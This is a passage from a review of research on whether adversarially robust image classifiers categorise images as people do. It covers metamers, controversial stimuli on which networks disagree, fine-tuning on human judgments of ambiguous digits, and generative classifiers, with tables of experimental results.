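This casts doubt on the idea that robustness alone is enough to produce recognisable samples. Robust accuracy measures only sensitivity errors, while metamers, like invariance examples, test whether people keep their answer when the network does, so success on one test does not guarantee success on the other. Feather and colleagues also found that informal inspection predicted experimental results poorly, except for the largest effects, and informal inspection is the only evidence that the horses and dogs in the narrowest CIFAR-10 regions are recognisable.

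Like people, other networks mostly failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard network, but they did better on those of robust networks. Much of what a standard network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities, which may be why people recognise more of the metamers of robust networks.

### Moving as far as possible from the original

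Metamers keep a network's internal activity almost fixed, so they test only a small part of the images the network assigns to one class. The search by Tausani and colleagues covers more of them, because it preserves only the score for one class while moving as far as possible from the original image. Participants saw each resulting picture for only 50 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise. Overall, they recognised the robust network's pictures more often than the standard network's, but the difference was smaller when the search moved the network's late-stage activity, rather than the pixels, away from the original. The published tests compare the two networks only on average over the stages, so they don't establish whether any difference remained at the late stage.

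Other networks judged the same kinds of picture, along with metamers of the same photographs. Their average accuracy was as follows:

| Pictures made from | Judged by robust networks | Judged by standard networks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, late-stage metamers | 12% | 31% |
| Robust network, late-stage metamers | 99% | 99% |
| Standard network, pixels pushed away | 22% | 40% |
| Robust network, pixels pushed away | 94% | 84% |
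| Standard network, late stage pushed away | 64% | 78% |
| Robust network, late stage pushed away | 89% | 72% |

Robust training helped in every comparison except the late-stage search evaluated by standard networks. There, the standard network's pictures did slightly better, but the difference is within the margin of error.

Metamers and pushed-away pictures give different results because they lie at different distances from the original photograph. In the robust network's late-stage activity, a metamer was about 8 units from its original, while two photographs of the same class were 239 apart and a pushed-away picture was 406 from its original. Robust training therefore makes the close images that a network treats as equivalent look right, but does less for the most distant ones. The image generator probably also helped the standard network, whose metamers were made without a generator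 and looked like noise.

These results come from a network trained with an ℓ2 budget, but Tausani and colleagues also tried one trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Other ℓ∞-trained networks recognised its pictures as well or better when the search worked at deeper stages. No person judged these pictures, so the agreement may reflect only what networks with the same training have in common. In the nine-way experiment on people's categories, ℓ∞-trained networks guided weaker attacks than ℓ2-trained ones.

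Borji dropped the generator and altered CIFAR-10 photographs by at least a set distance while keeping the network's answer the same. A standard ResNet-18 gave the correct label with almost full confidence at every distance. The five people in the pilot recognised 85% of the unaltered pictures, 37% at an ℓ2 distance of 8 and 8% at a distance of 16. At 16, they mostly answered that they could not tell. Each distance had only 12 to 23 judgments, but the drop is large enough to be clear.

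The same procedure worked every time on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 45% robust accuracy. Any good classifier gives the same label to very different pictures of a dog, so this is a fault only if people no longer see the dog. The participants saw only pictures made from the standard network, and the robust network's pictures may have kept more of the object, as its metamers would suggest.

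## Images on which robust networks disagree, judged by people

If two networks give different answers to the same image, people cannot agree with both. An experimenter can therefore look for misplaced boundaries by finding images on which two networks disagree and asking people what they see, without knowing the right answers in advance. When researchers did this with robust ImageNet networks, people mostly agreed with one another, but each network matched their answers about half the time.

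### Setting two networks against each other

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, introduced such images and called them controversial. To make one, they pick two networks, A and B, and two classes, say the digits 7 and 3. They start from random noise and change the pixels to raise the score

score(x) = min{ p_A(7 | x), p_B(3 | x) }

The score is high only if A confidently answers "7" and B confidently answers "3". If A gives "7" a probability of 0.95 but B gives "3" only 0.2, the score is 0.2, and the search has to raise B's probability for "3". The full formula also requires each network to give the other's class a low probability, because Golan and colleagues let a network detect several classes in one image, or none. They counted an image as controversial if its score was at least 0.75.

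Ordinary attacks rely on the assumption that people still see the original class afterwards, which was false for some of the CIFAR-10 attacks. Controversial images, on which two networks disagree, avoid this assumption because people label them after they are made. Both networks can be wrong, for instance when people see a third class or none.

Golan and colleagues compared nine MNIST classifiers and seven CIFAR-10 classifiers. Thirty people judged 720 controversial digits and 100 ordinary ones, rating how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. Another 60 people did the same for CIFAR-10 classes. The experimenters then correlated each person's ratings with each network's probabilities, and averaged over people:

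| Networks | Controversial images | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four without adversarial training | 0.434 to 0.498 | 0.918 to 0.921 |
| MNIST, robust (ℓ∞, 0.3) | 0.459 | 0.890 |
| MNIST, robust (ℓ2, 2) | 0.565 | 0.887 |
| CIFAR-10, three without adversarial training | 0.162 to 0.208 | 0.795 to 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10, robust (ℓ∞, 8/255) | 0.340 | 0.696 |
| CIFAR-10, robust (ℓ2, 1) | 0.337 | 0.622 |

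On controversial CIFAR-10 images, the robust networks predicted people's ratings much better than the standard ones. On MNIST, only the network trained with an ℓ2 budget had a clear advantage. On ordinary images, the standard networks predicted the ratings better, as one would expect from the robust networks' lower clean accuracy. The robust and standard networks also had different architectures, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference. No network predicted a person's ratings as well as the other participants' average did.

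On images where a robust network and a standard one disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust network. Images on which two robust networks disagreed were often unrecognisable. Such images show that a network is confident when it shouldn't be, but they are a poor test of where the boundary between two classes lies, because people have no firm answer to compare with. The networks had also learned only to distinguish classes of object, such as cats and horses, and not to distinguish objects from meaningless patterns.

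### Four robust ImageNet networks

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, solved this problem by searching only among pictures that an image generator can produce. Their generator, BigGAN, turns 128 random numbers and a mixture of classes into a picture. The search adjusts those numbers, plus two more that set the mixture of the two target classes, to minimise

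loss(x) = −log p_A(a | x) − log p_B(b | x)

where a is the class assigned to network A and b is a different class assigned to network B. If both networks give their class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.2. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.1, it is about 2.3, so convincing one network is not enough.

The search does not use gradients, so hiding a network's gradients, which can defeat PGD, gives no protection against it. In each of up to 500 rounds, the search tries 22 candidates and shifts towards the better ones. The resulting pictures do not always look natural, but all of them contain something like an object.

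Two of the four networks were convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two were transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). All were adversarially trained with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. On a sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, their accuracy ranged from 71% to 80% without an attack and from 42% to 62% under AutoAttack.

The target classes were four animals (indigo bird, tailed frog, golden retriever and lion) and four vehicles (container ship, garbage truck, race car and military plane). For each of the six pairs of networks and each of the 56 ordered pairs of classes, the experimenters ran the search eight times and kept the three most controversial pictures, 1,008 in all. Only 17 of these pictures needed extra runs. Disagreements between robust networks are thus easy to find for any two of the networks and any two of these classes.

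Sixty people recruited online each judged 168 pictures, and every picture received ten judgments. For each picture, they chose between the two target classes, with no time limit, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They did not know that the two classes were the predictions of two networks.

### People agreed with one another but not with the networks

Reznik and colleagues first scored each network on the 504 pictures made to set its answer against another network's. For comparison, they predicted each participant's answer from the majority answer of the other nine people who judged the same picture. Guessing would give 50%.

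| Answers compared | Match with the four networks | Match with other participants' majority |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 48.6% to 51.3% | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Answers marked "certain" | 48.0% to 52.6% | 92.6% to 93.5% |
| Pictures with unanimous answers | 45.3% to 54.5% | 100% by definition |

Even on pictures where all ten people gave the same answer, a network matched it about half the time, so confusing pictures can't explain the networks' low scores.

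A finer measure, which also takes confidence into account, showed a little agreement. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15 and ResNet-101 scored 0.10, both reliably above zero, but the two transformers' scores were not reliably different from zero. Predictions from other participants scored about 0.74 on the full set of pictures.

### Why two opponents must average 50%

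An obvious objection to the figures near 50% is that their average over the four networks has to be 50%, whatever people see. The two networks behind each picture give opposite answers, and participants can choose only between those two answers, so every response matches exactly one network. The four figures (51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%) do average 50%.

The individual figures are therefore evidence, but their average is not. If one network had the same boundary as people, participants would choose its answer over that of each of the other three networks. Reznik and colleagues simulated this by using one network's predictions to generate answers for 60 imaginary participants, with enough random variation to make them as inconsistent as the real ones. That network matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the answers, depending on which of the four they used. The other three would then have to average about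 38% to keep the overall average the same. In the real experiment, none of the four networks matched people's answers much more often than the others.

The simulation shows that none of these networks categorises the pictures as people do, but it does not show how often they go wrong. Suppose two networks each agree with people on 99% of images and make their mistakes on different ones. They disagree with each other on 2% of images, and each is right on half of those. Both would therefore score 50% in a test that used only images on which they disagree, the same score that two poor networks would get.

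### Networks that had no part in making the pictures

Networks that the search did not target give a better measure of the gap. When Reznik and colleagues scored each of the four networks on the pictures made with the other three, agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. They then tested another 17 robust networks from RobustBench on all 1,008 pictures. These matched people's answers 67.3% of the time on average, with a range from 60.7% to 73.2%.

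Two participants who judged the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time. A network and a participant agreed 14 percentage points less often (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Pairs of the 17 networks agreed on 67.2% of the pictures, about as often as a network agreed with a participant.

This comparison is fairer than the first because the search exploited the weaknesses of two networks, and nobody can run the same search on a person, who might also have weaknesses. The large improvement on untargeted pictures suggests that many of the errors are specific to one network, as with the metamers that other networks failed to recognise.

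The pictures are still a biased sample, because each one comes from a search that made at least one robust network disagree with people or with a plausible reading of the picture. Similar networks may share the error, and nine of the 17 have a ConvNeXt or Swin architecture, as do two of the original four. On ordinary photographs, any of the 17 could presumably tell a lion from a container ship nearly every time. The 67% was measured on unusually difficult pictures, so agreement over all images that people can recognise could be much higher.

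More robust networks did not agree better with people. Among the 17 networks, accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 39% to 61%. Reznik and colleagues correlated each of two measures of agreement with accuracy under PGD, clean accuracy and network size. The six rank correlations lay between −0.31 and 0.15, and none was statistically significant. With only 17 networks, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.5 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate link. However, a larger study of 118 models, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025), also found only a weak correlation between adversarial robustness and average alignment with human vision.

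Some adversarial training may bring a network closer to people even if further gains in robust accuracy do not. That would reconcile the results for the 17 networks with those of Golan and colleagues, whose robust CIFAR-10 networks did much better than standard ones. Golan and colleagues compared networks with and without adversarial training, while the 17 networks all had it.

### Local robustness and agreement on the boundary

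Reznik and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the space outside the ε-balls, which the training objective doesn't directly constrain. A network that keeps the same answer within each ball is robust only locally. To share a decision boundary with people, it must change its answer at the same images they do, including images far from any photograph.

Adversarial training covers only a small region, the ε-ball, around each training photograph. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, shifting every value by 4/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 6, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Most of the space between photographs therefore lies outside every ε-ball.

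A one-dimensional example shows how this could produce the results. All photographs of dogs are at 0, all photographs of cats are at 10, and the budget is 1. People switch from "dog" to "cat" at 5, network A at 3, and network B at 7.

Both networks have perfect clean and robust accuracy, but they disagree on every image between 3 and 7. People agree with B from 3 to 5 and with A from 5 to 7, so each network matches people on half of the disputed images. A third network with its boundary at 4 matches people on three-quarters of these images, and a fourth with its boundary at 5 matches them on all. Doubling the perturbation budget to 2 doesn't change these results, because all four networks still have perfect robust accuracy.

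The example reproduces the scores near 50%, the better scores of untargeted networks and the lack of a link with robustness. It is only a plausible explanation, because Reznik and colleagues did not train any networks to test it. Adversarial training also has some influence far outside the balls, because perturbations ten times the training budget shift people's answers. But the training objective doesn't guarantee that this influence puts the boundary in the right place.

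Distance from the training images may not be the only cause of disagreement. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports that robust networks agree less with one another on regular images as their robustness increases, although the mechanisms behind their internal representations become more similar. It attributes this to final classification layers that have probably not finished converging. If the same is true of the ImageNet networks, training only the last layer for longer might remove some of their disagreements, and testing this would take fairly little compute.

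### How far the ImageNet result extends

All 21 robust networks were designed to resist attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Networks trained with ℓ2 budgets might agree better with people. They did on the controversial digits, and in the nine-way experiment of Gaziv and colleagues, their perturbations affected people's answers more. But on controversial CIFAR-10 images, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training gave almost the same result.

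The choice of classes also matters, because 32 of the 56 ordered pairs combine an animal with a vehicle, and people may be able to choose between "lion" and "garbage truck" from a rough impression of colour or outline. Participants could not answer "neither", and some pictures looked ambiguous on informal inspection, so a consistent answer may sometimes mean only that a picture looks more like one class than the other. Participants marked many answers "certain", which makes this unlikely as a general explanation. Still, an experiment with more labels could find less agreement among people, and closely related classes might give a different gap.

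The comparison included no standard networks, so it shows that the robust networks' boundaries did not match people's on these pictures, but not whether adversarial training moved them closer or farther away. The 17 additional networks also differed in training data, method and architecture, with only one trained copy of each, so their ranking does not show which training choices help.

### Classifiers that also model the images

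Reznik and colleagues suggest generative classifiers as one way to constrain the boundary where adversarial training doesn't. An ordinary (discriminative) classifier learns only the probability of each class given an image. A generative classifier learns how probable an image is under each class, and chooses the class under which the image is most probable. To do this well, it has to learn what cats look like as a whole, not just which features separate them from dogs.

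On the controversial digits, a generative model with a separate network for each digit correlated with people's ratings at 0.671, compared with 0.565 for the better of the two robust networks. But on ordinary digits it scored only 0.779, well below the discriminative networks. A much simpler generative method that compares pixels with those of the training images reached 0.621 on controversial digits but only 0.080 on controversial CIFAR-10 images. These results suggest that modelling the images helps only if the model represents them well enough.

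For CIFAR-10, Golan and colleagues used a joint energy model, a hybrid network trained both to classify images and to assign high probability to real ones. It had the highest overall correlation with people's judgments, 0.434, against 0.387 for the better robust network. But this advantage came from the ordinary images. On the controversial ones, the hybrid scored 0.351 and the robust networks 0.340 and 0.337, and the difference was not significant. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the hybrid over adversarial training for images on which networks disagree.

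Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the mixture while keeping the architecture and data the same. They trained joint energy models to maximise

α · (generative objective) + (1 − α) · (discriminative objective)

after rescaling the generative part so that both had comparable influence. At α = 0 the network learns only to classify, and at α = 1 it learns only to model images. They then compared the networks with people on six tests, including judgments of similarity and gloss, and the image regions that people find informative. Some mixture was best on every test, with α between 0.3 and 0.8. The match with the spread of people's answers on CIFAR-10, for instance, was best at 0.8, although the networks had never trained on those answers.

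This experiment is better controlled than most comparisons of the two approaches, but its headline result is weaker than it sounds. The experimenters trained 11 networks along the scale. If the best network on each test were chosen at random, it would fall between the two ends on all six tests about 30% of the time. The network at α = 1 was also not trained to classify, so its failure on several tests is unsurprising. Adding some generative training to a classifier helped on all six tests, which is a more useful finding. None of the tests used controversial images.

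Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned large image generators into classifiers. They added noise to a picture, had a generator restore it once for each possible class, using prompts such as "A bad photo of a dog", and chose the class whose restored picture came closest to the original. They tested three generators on distorted pictures, sketches and silhouettes that 90 people had also classified.

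One measure was error consistency, which is 1 if a classifier and a person misclassify exactly the same images and 0 if their errors overlap no more than expected by chance. Another was shape bias, measured on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. Google's image generator Imagen had an error consistency of 0.31, the highest of any model at the time, and a shape bias of 99%.

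However, Imagen classified the pictures only after shrinking them to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, gave a discriminative model the same disadvantage. They took OpenCLIP, a version of the CLIP model, and shrank or blurred its input without any further training:

| Classifier | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
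|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

The blurred discriminative model's errors are more human-like than Imagen's, so Imagen's result is no longer good evidence for generative training. Wolff and colleagues chose the amount of blur that scored best on the test pictures, which favours their model slightly. But they got almost the same error consistency, 0.365, with a filter based on earlier measurements of human vision. People saw the pictures for only 200 milliseconds, and human vision is much less sensitive to fine detail at such short exposures.

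Shrinking does not explain everything, because Stable Diffusion, another generator in the study by Jaini and colleagues, worked with pictures of 512 by 512 pixels and still had a shape bias of 93%. However, its error consistency was only 0.26, below that of the unblurred OpenCLIP. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) also found that generative classifiers were more accurate than discriminative ones on five image and text benchmarks where the test data differ systematically from the training data.

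Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, one of the inventors of controversial images, thinks that human vision combines a fast discriminative guess with generative computations that get more out of limited visual information. He describes this in the Zuckerman Institute's 2026 interview *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*. The experiments with mixed training fit this view, but they compare behaviour, and different computations can lead to the same answers.

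Nobody has yet tested whether generative classifiers agree better with people on controversial ImageNet pictures. One obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* points out that a classifier built on a diffusion model, the type of generator used in Imagen and Stable Diffusion, must process an image separately for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Making new controversial pictures with such a classifier as one of the disagreeing models would take thousands of these evaluations per picture. Scoring one on the existing 1,008 pictures would take far less work, because each picture requires a choice between only two classes and the human answers are already public.

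## Training a network's boundary on human judgments

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned networks on people's answers to their ambiguous, digit-like images from near networks' boundaries, continuing the training from the existing weights. The fine-tuned networks predicted people's answers much better. Networks tuned to one person's answers predicted that person's answers slightly better still, so the human boundary differs somewhat between individuals.

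### Two ways to generate an ambiguous digit

Wei and colleagues started with five MNIST classifiers trained in the ordinary way: a vision transformer, two convolutional networks (VGG and CORNet), a fully connected network, and logistic regression, whose boundaries are flat. They used two methods to make images between a chosen pair of digits, such as 3 and 7.

The first method uses one network and looks for an image to which it gives both digits the same probability, by lowering

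loss(x) = −½ log p(3 | x) − ½ log p(7 | x)

The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when each of the two digits has a probability of 0.5. It rises to 1.20 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, or if both are 0.3 and the other digits share the rest. A good image must therefore have similar probabilities for the two digits and very low probabilities for the other eight.

The second method searches for a controversial image, which one network confidently classifies as a 3 and another as a 7. It uses the same form of loss as the search for disagreements between robust ImageNet networks. A controversial image lies between the two networks' boundaries rather than on either one.

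Lowering these losses by changing pixels alone gave noisy pictures that people labelled almost at random. Wei and colleagues therefore used a diffusion model trained on MNIST, which turns random noise into a digit by removing a little noise at a time. After each of 50 such steps, they shifted the image slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

next image = denoised image − γ · ∇loss

The denoising keeps the picture close to ordinary handwriting, while the second term makes it ambiguous. The strength γ was 0.1. In a separate experiment, 276 people judged whether generated images were digits at all, and a small network trained on their answers helped steer the generator and discard meaningless shapes. Wei and colleagues kept an image from the first method only if both digits had a probability above 0.4, and an image from the second only if each network gave its own digit a probability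 above 0.9.

### What people answered

Four hundred people each labelled 500 images with a digit from 0 to 9, without a time limit. Ten of the 500 were ordinary MNIST digits that served as attention checks. Wei and colleagues excluded the 154 people who got fewer than 70% of these right, and named the remaining collection variMNIST. It contains 116,715 answers from 246 people on 19,943 images. The exclusions removed a large share of the participants, more than a third, but someone who mislabels that many ordinary digits is more likely to be inattentive than to have unusual perception.

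On nearly 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits. Wei and colleagues counted such an image as a success if each of the two digits also received at least 10% of the answers. Each image received only about six answers, so one person choosing the second digit was enough to meet the 10% threshold, and some successes may be slips rather than real ambiguity.

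The success rate was above 35% for the digit pairs 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. A network's boundary is therefore a good place to look for the human boundary only for some pairs of digits.

When two networks disagreed, people chose the digit assigned to CORNet or VGG nearly 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for the transformer and the fully connected network and 20% for logistic regression. All five classify at least 92% of ordinary digits correctly, so they differ much less in test accuracy than on the images between classes.

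### Fine-tuning on the group's answers

For the group-level training, Wei and colleagues mixed ordinary MNIST digits and variMNIST images in equal parts and held back a fifth of the data for testing. Accuracy in predicting people's answers to held-out variMNIST images rose by about 20 percentage points. Accuracy on ordinary digits hardly changed, except in logistic regression, where it fell.

The networks also became better at predicting which images people would disagree on. The measure was entropy, which is zero when all the answers (or all of a network's probability) go to one digit and grows as they spread across more digits. For VGG, the rank correlation between its entropy and the entropy of people's answers rose from 0.08 to 0.74.

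These gains look larger than they would on a neutral set of images, because the choice of images lowered the starting values. Each network helped to generate 6,000 of the 20,000 images (30%), and the method set its uncertainty on them in advance, at either a near tie or high confidence. On those images, the original network's entropy could hardly track people's, and its answers were bound to be unreliable. Part of the improvement therefore comes from correcting errors that the experimenters had searched for.

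The networks may have gained from learning how people's answers spread, or just from having better labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They had 480 people label a sample from MNIST and an existing set of blended digits whose original labels came from a network. About six people labelled each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. The majority answer differed from the original label on about a third of the blended digits and 3% of the MNIST ones.

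They then trained a small convolutional network on the blended digits with three kinds of label and tested how often it predicted people's majority answer:

| Labels used in training | Images with unanimous answers | Images with divided answers |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from a network | 77.7% | 56.3% |
| People's majority answer | 92.5% | 60.7% |
| The full spread of people's answers | 96.5% | 65.1% |

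Correcting the labels gave most of the gain on images that people agreed about unanimously. On images that divided people, correcting the labels and training on the spread of people's answers added 4.4 points each. Training on the spread also brought the network's probabilities much closer to it. If variMNIST behaves similarly, much of the 20-point gain came from labeling the generated images as people see them, and a smaller part from training on where people disagree.

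### Boundaries that differ from person to person

Wei and colleagues next fine-tuned a copy of the group network for each participant, giving extra weight to that person's own answers. Accuracy in predicting each person's answers rose by another 5 percentage points on average and improved for 241 of the 246 people, mainly on the images with the most divided answers. Each person had given about 475 answers, a fifth of which were held out for testing, so the average gain amounts to about five images per person.

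Suppose half of all people call an image "4" and the other half call it "9". This split could arise in two ways. Each person might give the same answer every time, because some people's boundaries lie on one side of the image and some on the other. Or everyone's boundary might run through the image, so that each person answers at random. The group's answers look the same in both cases, but a network tuned to one person could match that person's answer on every such image in the first case and on only half of them in the second.

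The 5-point gain shows that at least some of the disagreement is stable, but not how much, since a few hundred answers may be too few to learn one person's boundary. Showing people the same image twice would measure the random part directly. A stable difference also may not come from perception. If someone tends to press "1" when in doubt, a network can learn that habit, and the task cannot distinguish the habit from seeing more 1s.

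Wei and colleagues also sorted the participants into eight clusters and found that a network tuned to one person predicted others in the same cluster better than people outside it. This is weak evidence for distinct types of perceiver, because the researchers formed the clusters from those same predictions.

A better test used images designed to make two particular people disagree. Eighteen people took part in a laboratory in six groups of three, and each group gave three pairs, for 18 pairs in all. Each person labelled 500 variMNIST images, and Wei and colleagues tuned a network to that person's answers. For each pair, they then generated about 180 new images that one person's network classified as, say, "4" and the other person's as "9".

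An image counted as a success if the two people chose the two intended digits, one each, in either order. The success rate was about 3 percentage points higher than for the first-round images. Among the successes, the share in which each person chose the digit predicted for them rose by about 12 percentage points. The second result is better evidence of individual boundaries, because images that were more ambiguous for everyone would divide more pairs but would not affect who chose which digit. Both effects are modest and come from only 18 people.

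The same approach worked on other kinds of picture. For ImageNet, Wei and colleagues used the nine animal groups from the experiment of Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, and trained only a new final layer on top of the CLIP model. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, generated 1,678 faces with expressions between two of six emotions. Sixty-six people saw each face for a fifth of a second and gave 22,450 answers, or about 13 per image. The gains in predicting people's answers, in percentage points, were:

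| Pictures | Gain from the group's answers | Further gain from one person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | About 20 | About 5 |
| Nine animal groups | About 4 | About 2 |
| Facial expressions, three networks | 5, 14 and 35 | 2.5, 3.5 and 1 |

In one of the face networks, the correlation with people's uncertainty rose from 0.26 to 0.85. As with digits, training on the group's answers helped more than training on one person's. People seem to share most of the pattern, with smaller individual differences, although each person also supplied far less training data than the group.

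The human boundary is defined by the majority answer, so it summarizes many individual boundaries. A network that matched it exactly would still mispredict some people's answers. On the controversial pictures in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, about one answer in seven went against the majority of the other participants.

### Copied labels and collected answers

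Adversarial training does not account for disagreement between people, because it gives every point in an ε-ball the same single label. If four of six people call a digit "4" and two call it "9", the label is "4", and training raises the probability of "4" towards 1 throughout the ball. Fine-tuning on all six answers would instead train the network to give "4" a probability of about two-thirds.

Adversarial training can label a new worst-case image at every step because it copies the original image's label instead of asking people. It can do this only near the original image, and the copied label is wrong for any image in the ball that lies across the human boundary. People can label images at any distance, and their labels match the group's judgment apart from slips and errors due to small samples, but collecting them is slow. The 19,943 images in variMNIST cover only a tiny part of the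 boundaries in a 784-dimensional space, and nobody searched around each image for the worst nearby change.

The test is also limited because its held-out images came from the same diffusion model and five original networks as the training images. Fine-tuning gives a network a new boundary, which may be wrong in places that those images don't cover. Checking this would require generating new images on the new boundary and asking people to judge them. The two-person experiment did part of this by generating its images with the individually tuned networks. The share of images on which at least one person chose neither intended digit fell by 4 percentage points, so the new boundaries matched where people hesitate at least slightly better. Wei and colleagues add that images from networks' boundaries can't capture all human variability, such as cultural differences, and they propose repeating the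 cycle of generating images, collecting human judgments and training.

### Whether human judgments make a network robust

Wei and colleagues did not test their fine-tuned networks against adversarial attacks. Other experiments have tested whether training on human judgments improves robustness, which can mean either accuracy on natural images that differ from the training set or resistance to attacks within a perturbation budget.

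The evidence for the first kind is good. Peterson and colleagues trained eight architectures on the CIFAR-10 test images, using either the usual labels or the spread of people's answers. Training on people's answers raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on the original CIFAR-10 training images, which served as a test set. On a set of more distantly related ImageNet pictures, in which a zebra counts as a horse, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The spread of answers for each image helped more than the average spread for its class. A VGG network's loss against people's answers was 0.54 after fine-tuning on the usual labels, 0.42 with the class averages, and 0.34 with the spread for each image.

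Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used a different kind of judgment, in which people had seen three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. The researchers trained a teacher network to imitate these choices, had it judge many sets of three ImageNet images, and fine-tuned other networks on its judgments. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify. It also rose on test sets whose classes contain different subtypes from those in training.

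These gains may have little to do with class boundaries. On triplets that tested the boundary between two categories, ordinary classifiers already matched human judgments about as well as the consistency of those judgments allowed. The largest improvements were on broad relations, such as whether a lizard is more like another animal or a plant with a similar texture. ImageNet-A also involves no attacker, so a higher score there does not imply a larger margin.

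The evidence on attacks is weaker and partly negative. Hoak and colleagues compared networks' accuracy under AutoAttack with their scores on many separate tests of similarity to human behaviour. At ℓ∞ budgets of 0.5/255 and 1/255, the correlation was often negative. Average behavioural similarity explained about 7% of the variation in robust accuracy at the smallest budget, 0.25/255, and had no significant relation to robust accuracy at the two larger budgets, so a network that behaves like people on average won't necessarily resist attacks. Some individual tests did predict robustness well, especially those that measure whether a network relies on shape or texture. The study compared existing networks that differ in many ways, so it can't show how training on human judgments would affect any one of them.

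Human labels alone would not help much, plausibly because a standard network's boundary lies close to an ordinary photograph in directions that people ignore. Asking people about ambiguous images supplies examples far from the photograph, where their answers vary, but almost none along those nearby directions.

Human information can also guide adversarial training itself. Redgrave and Czajka compared their human outlines, which shield the bird from training attacks, with pixels chosen by a network and with friendly adversarial training, which uses the mildest changes that still cause an error and needs no human input. A ResNet-50 had these accuracies, with AutoAttack free to change the whole picture:

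| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 34.6% | 22.2% | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| Human outlines protected | 52.3% | 33.7% | 19.6% | 5.0% |
| Network-chosen pixels protected | 57.2% | 31.7% | 13.7% | 1.6% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 53.2% | 35.3% | 20.9% | 5.6% |

The human outlines gave better robustness than the network's choices at all three budgets, but lower clean accuracy. Friendly adversarial training, however, did slightly better than the outlines in every column, so milder training attacks can account for a gain of this size without any information about where people look.

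The small MNIST experiment by Rauter and colleagues is still the closest test of combining human labels with adversarial training. The human labels improved the network's agreement with people but lowered its resistance to PGD. Some loss of resistance is expected when the ball around a training image contains images that people label differently from it, because the adversarial examples and the human-labeled images then train the network toward different labels.

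Adversarial training and training on human judgments appear to be compatible when the task is judging similarity. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested how well networks predict which of two pictures people find more similar to a third. Adversarially trained versions of CLIP and of another image model, DINO, matched people's choices significantly better than the original versions. They achieved the best results for single networks both before and after fine-tuning on human judgments, and the resulting similarity measures were hard to attack. This task has no class labels to copy, so it avoids the conflict that arises when an ε-ball crosses the human boundary.
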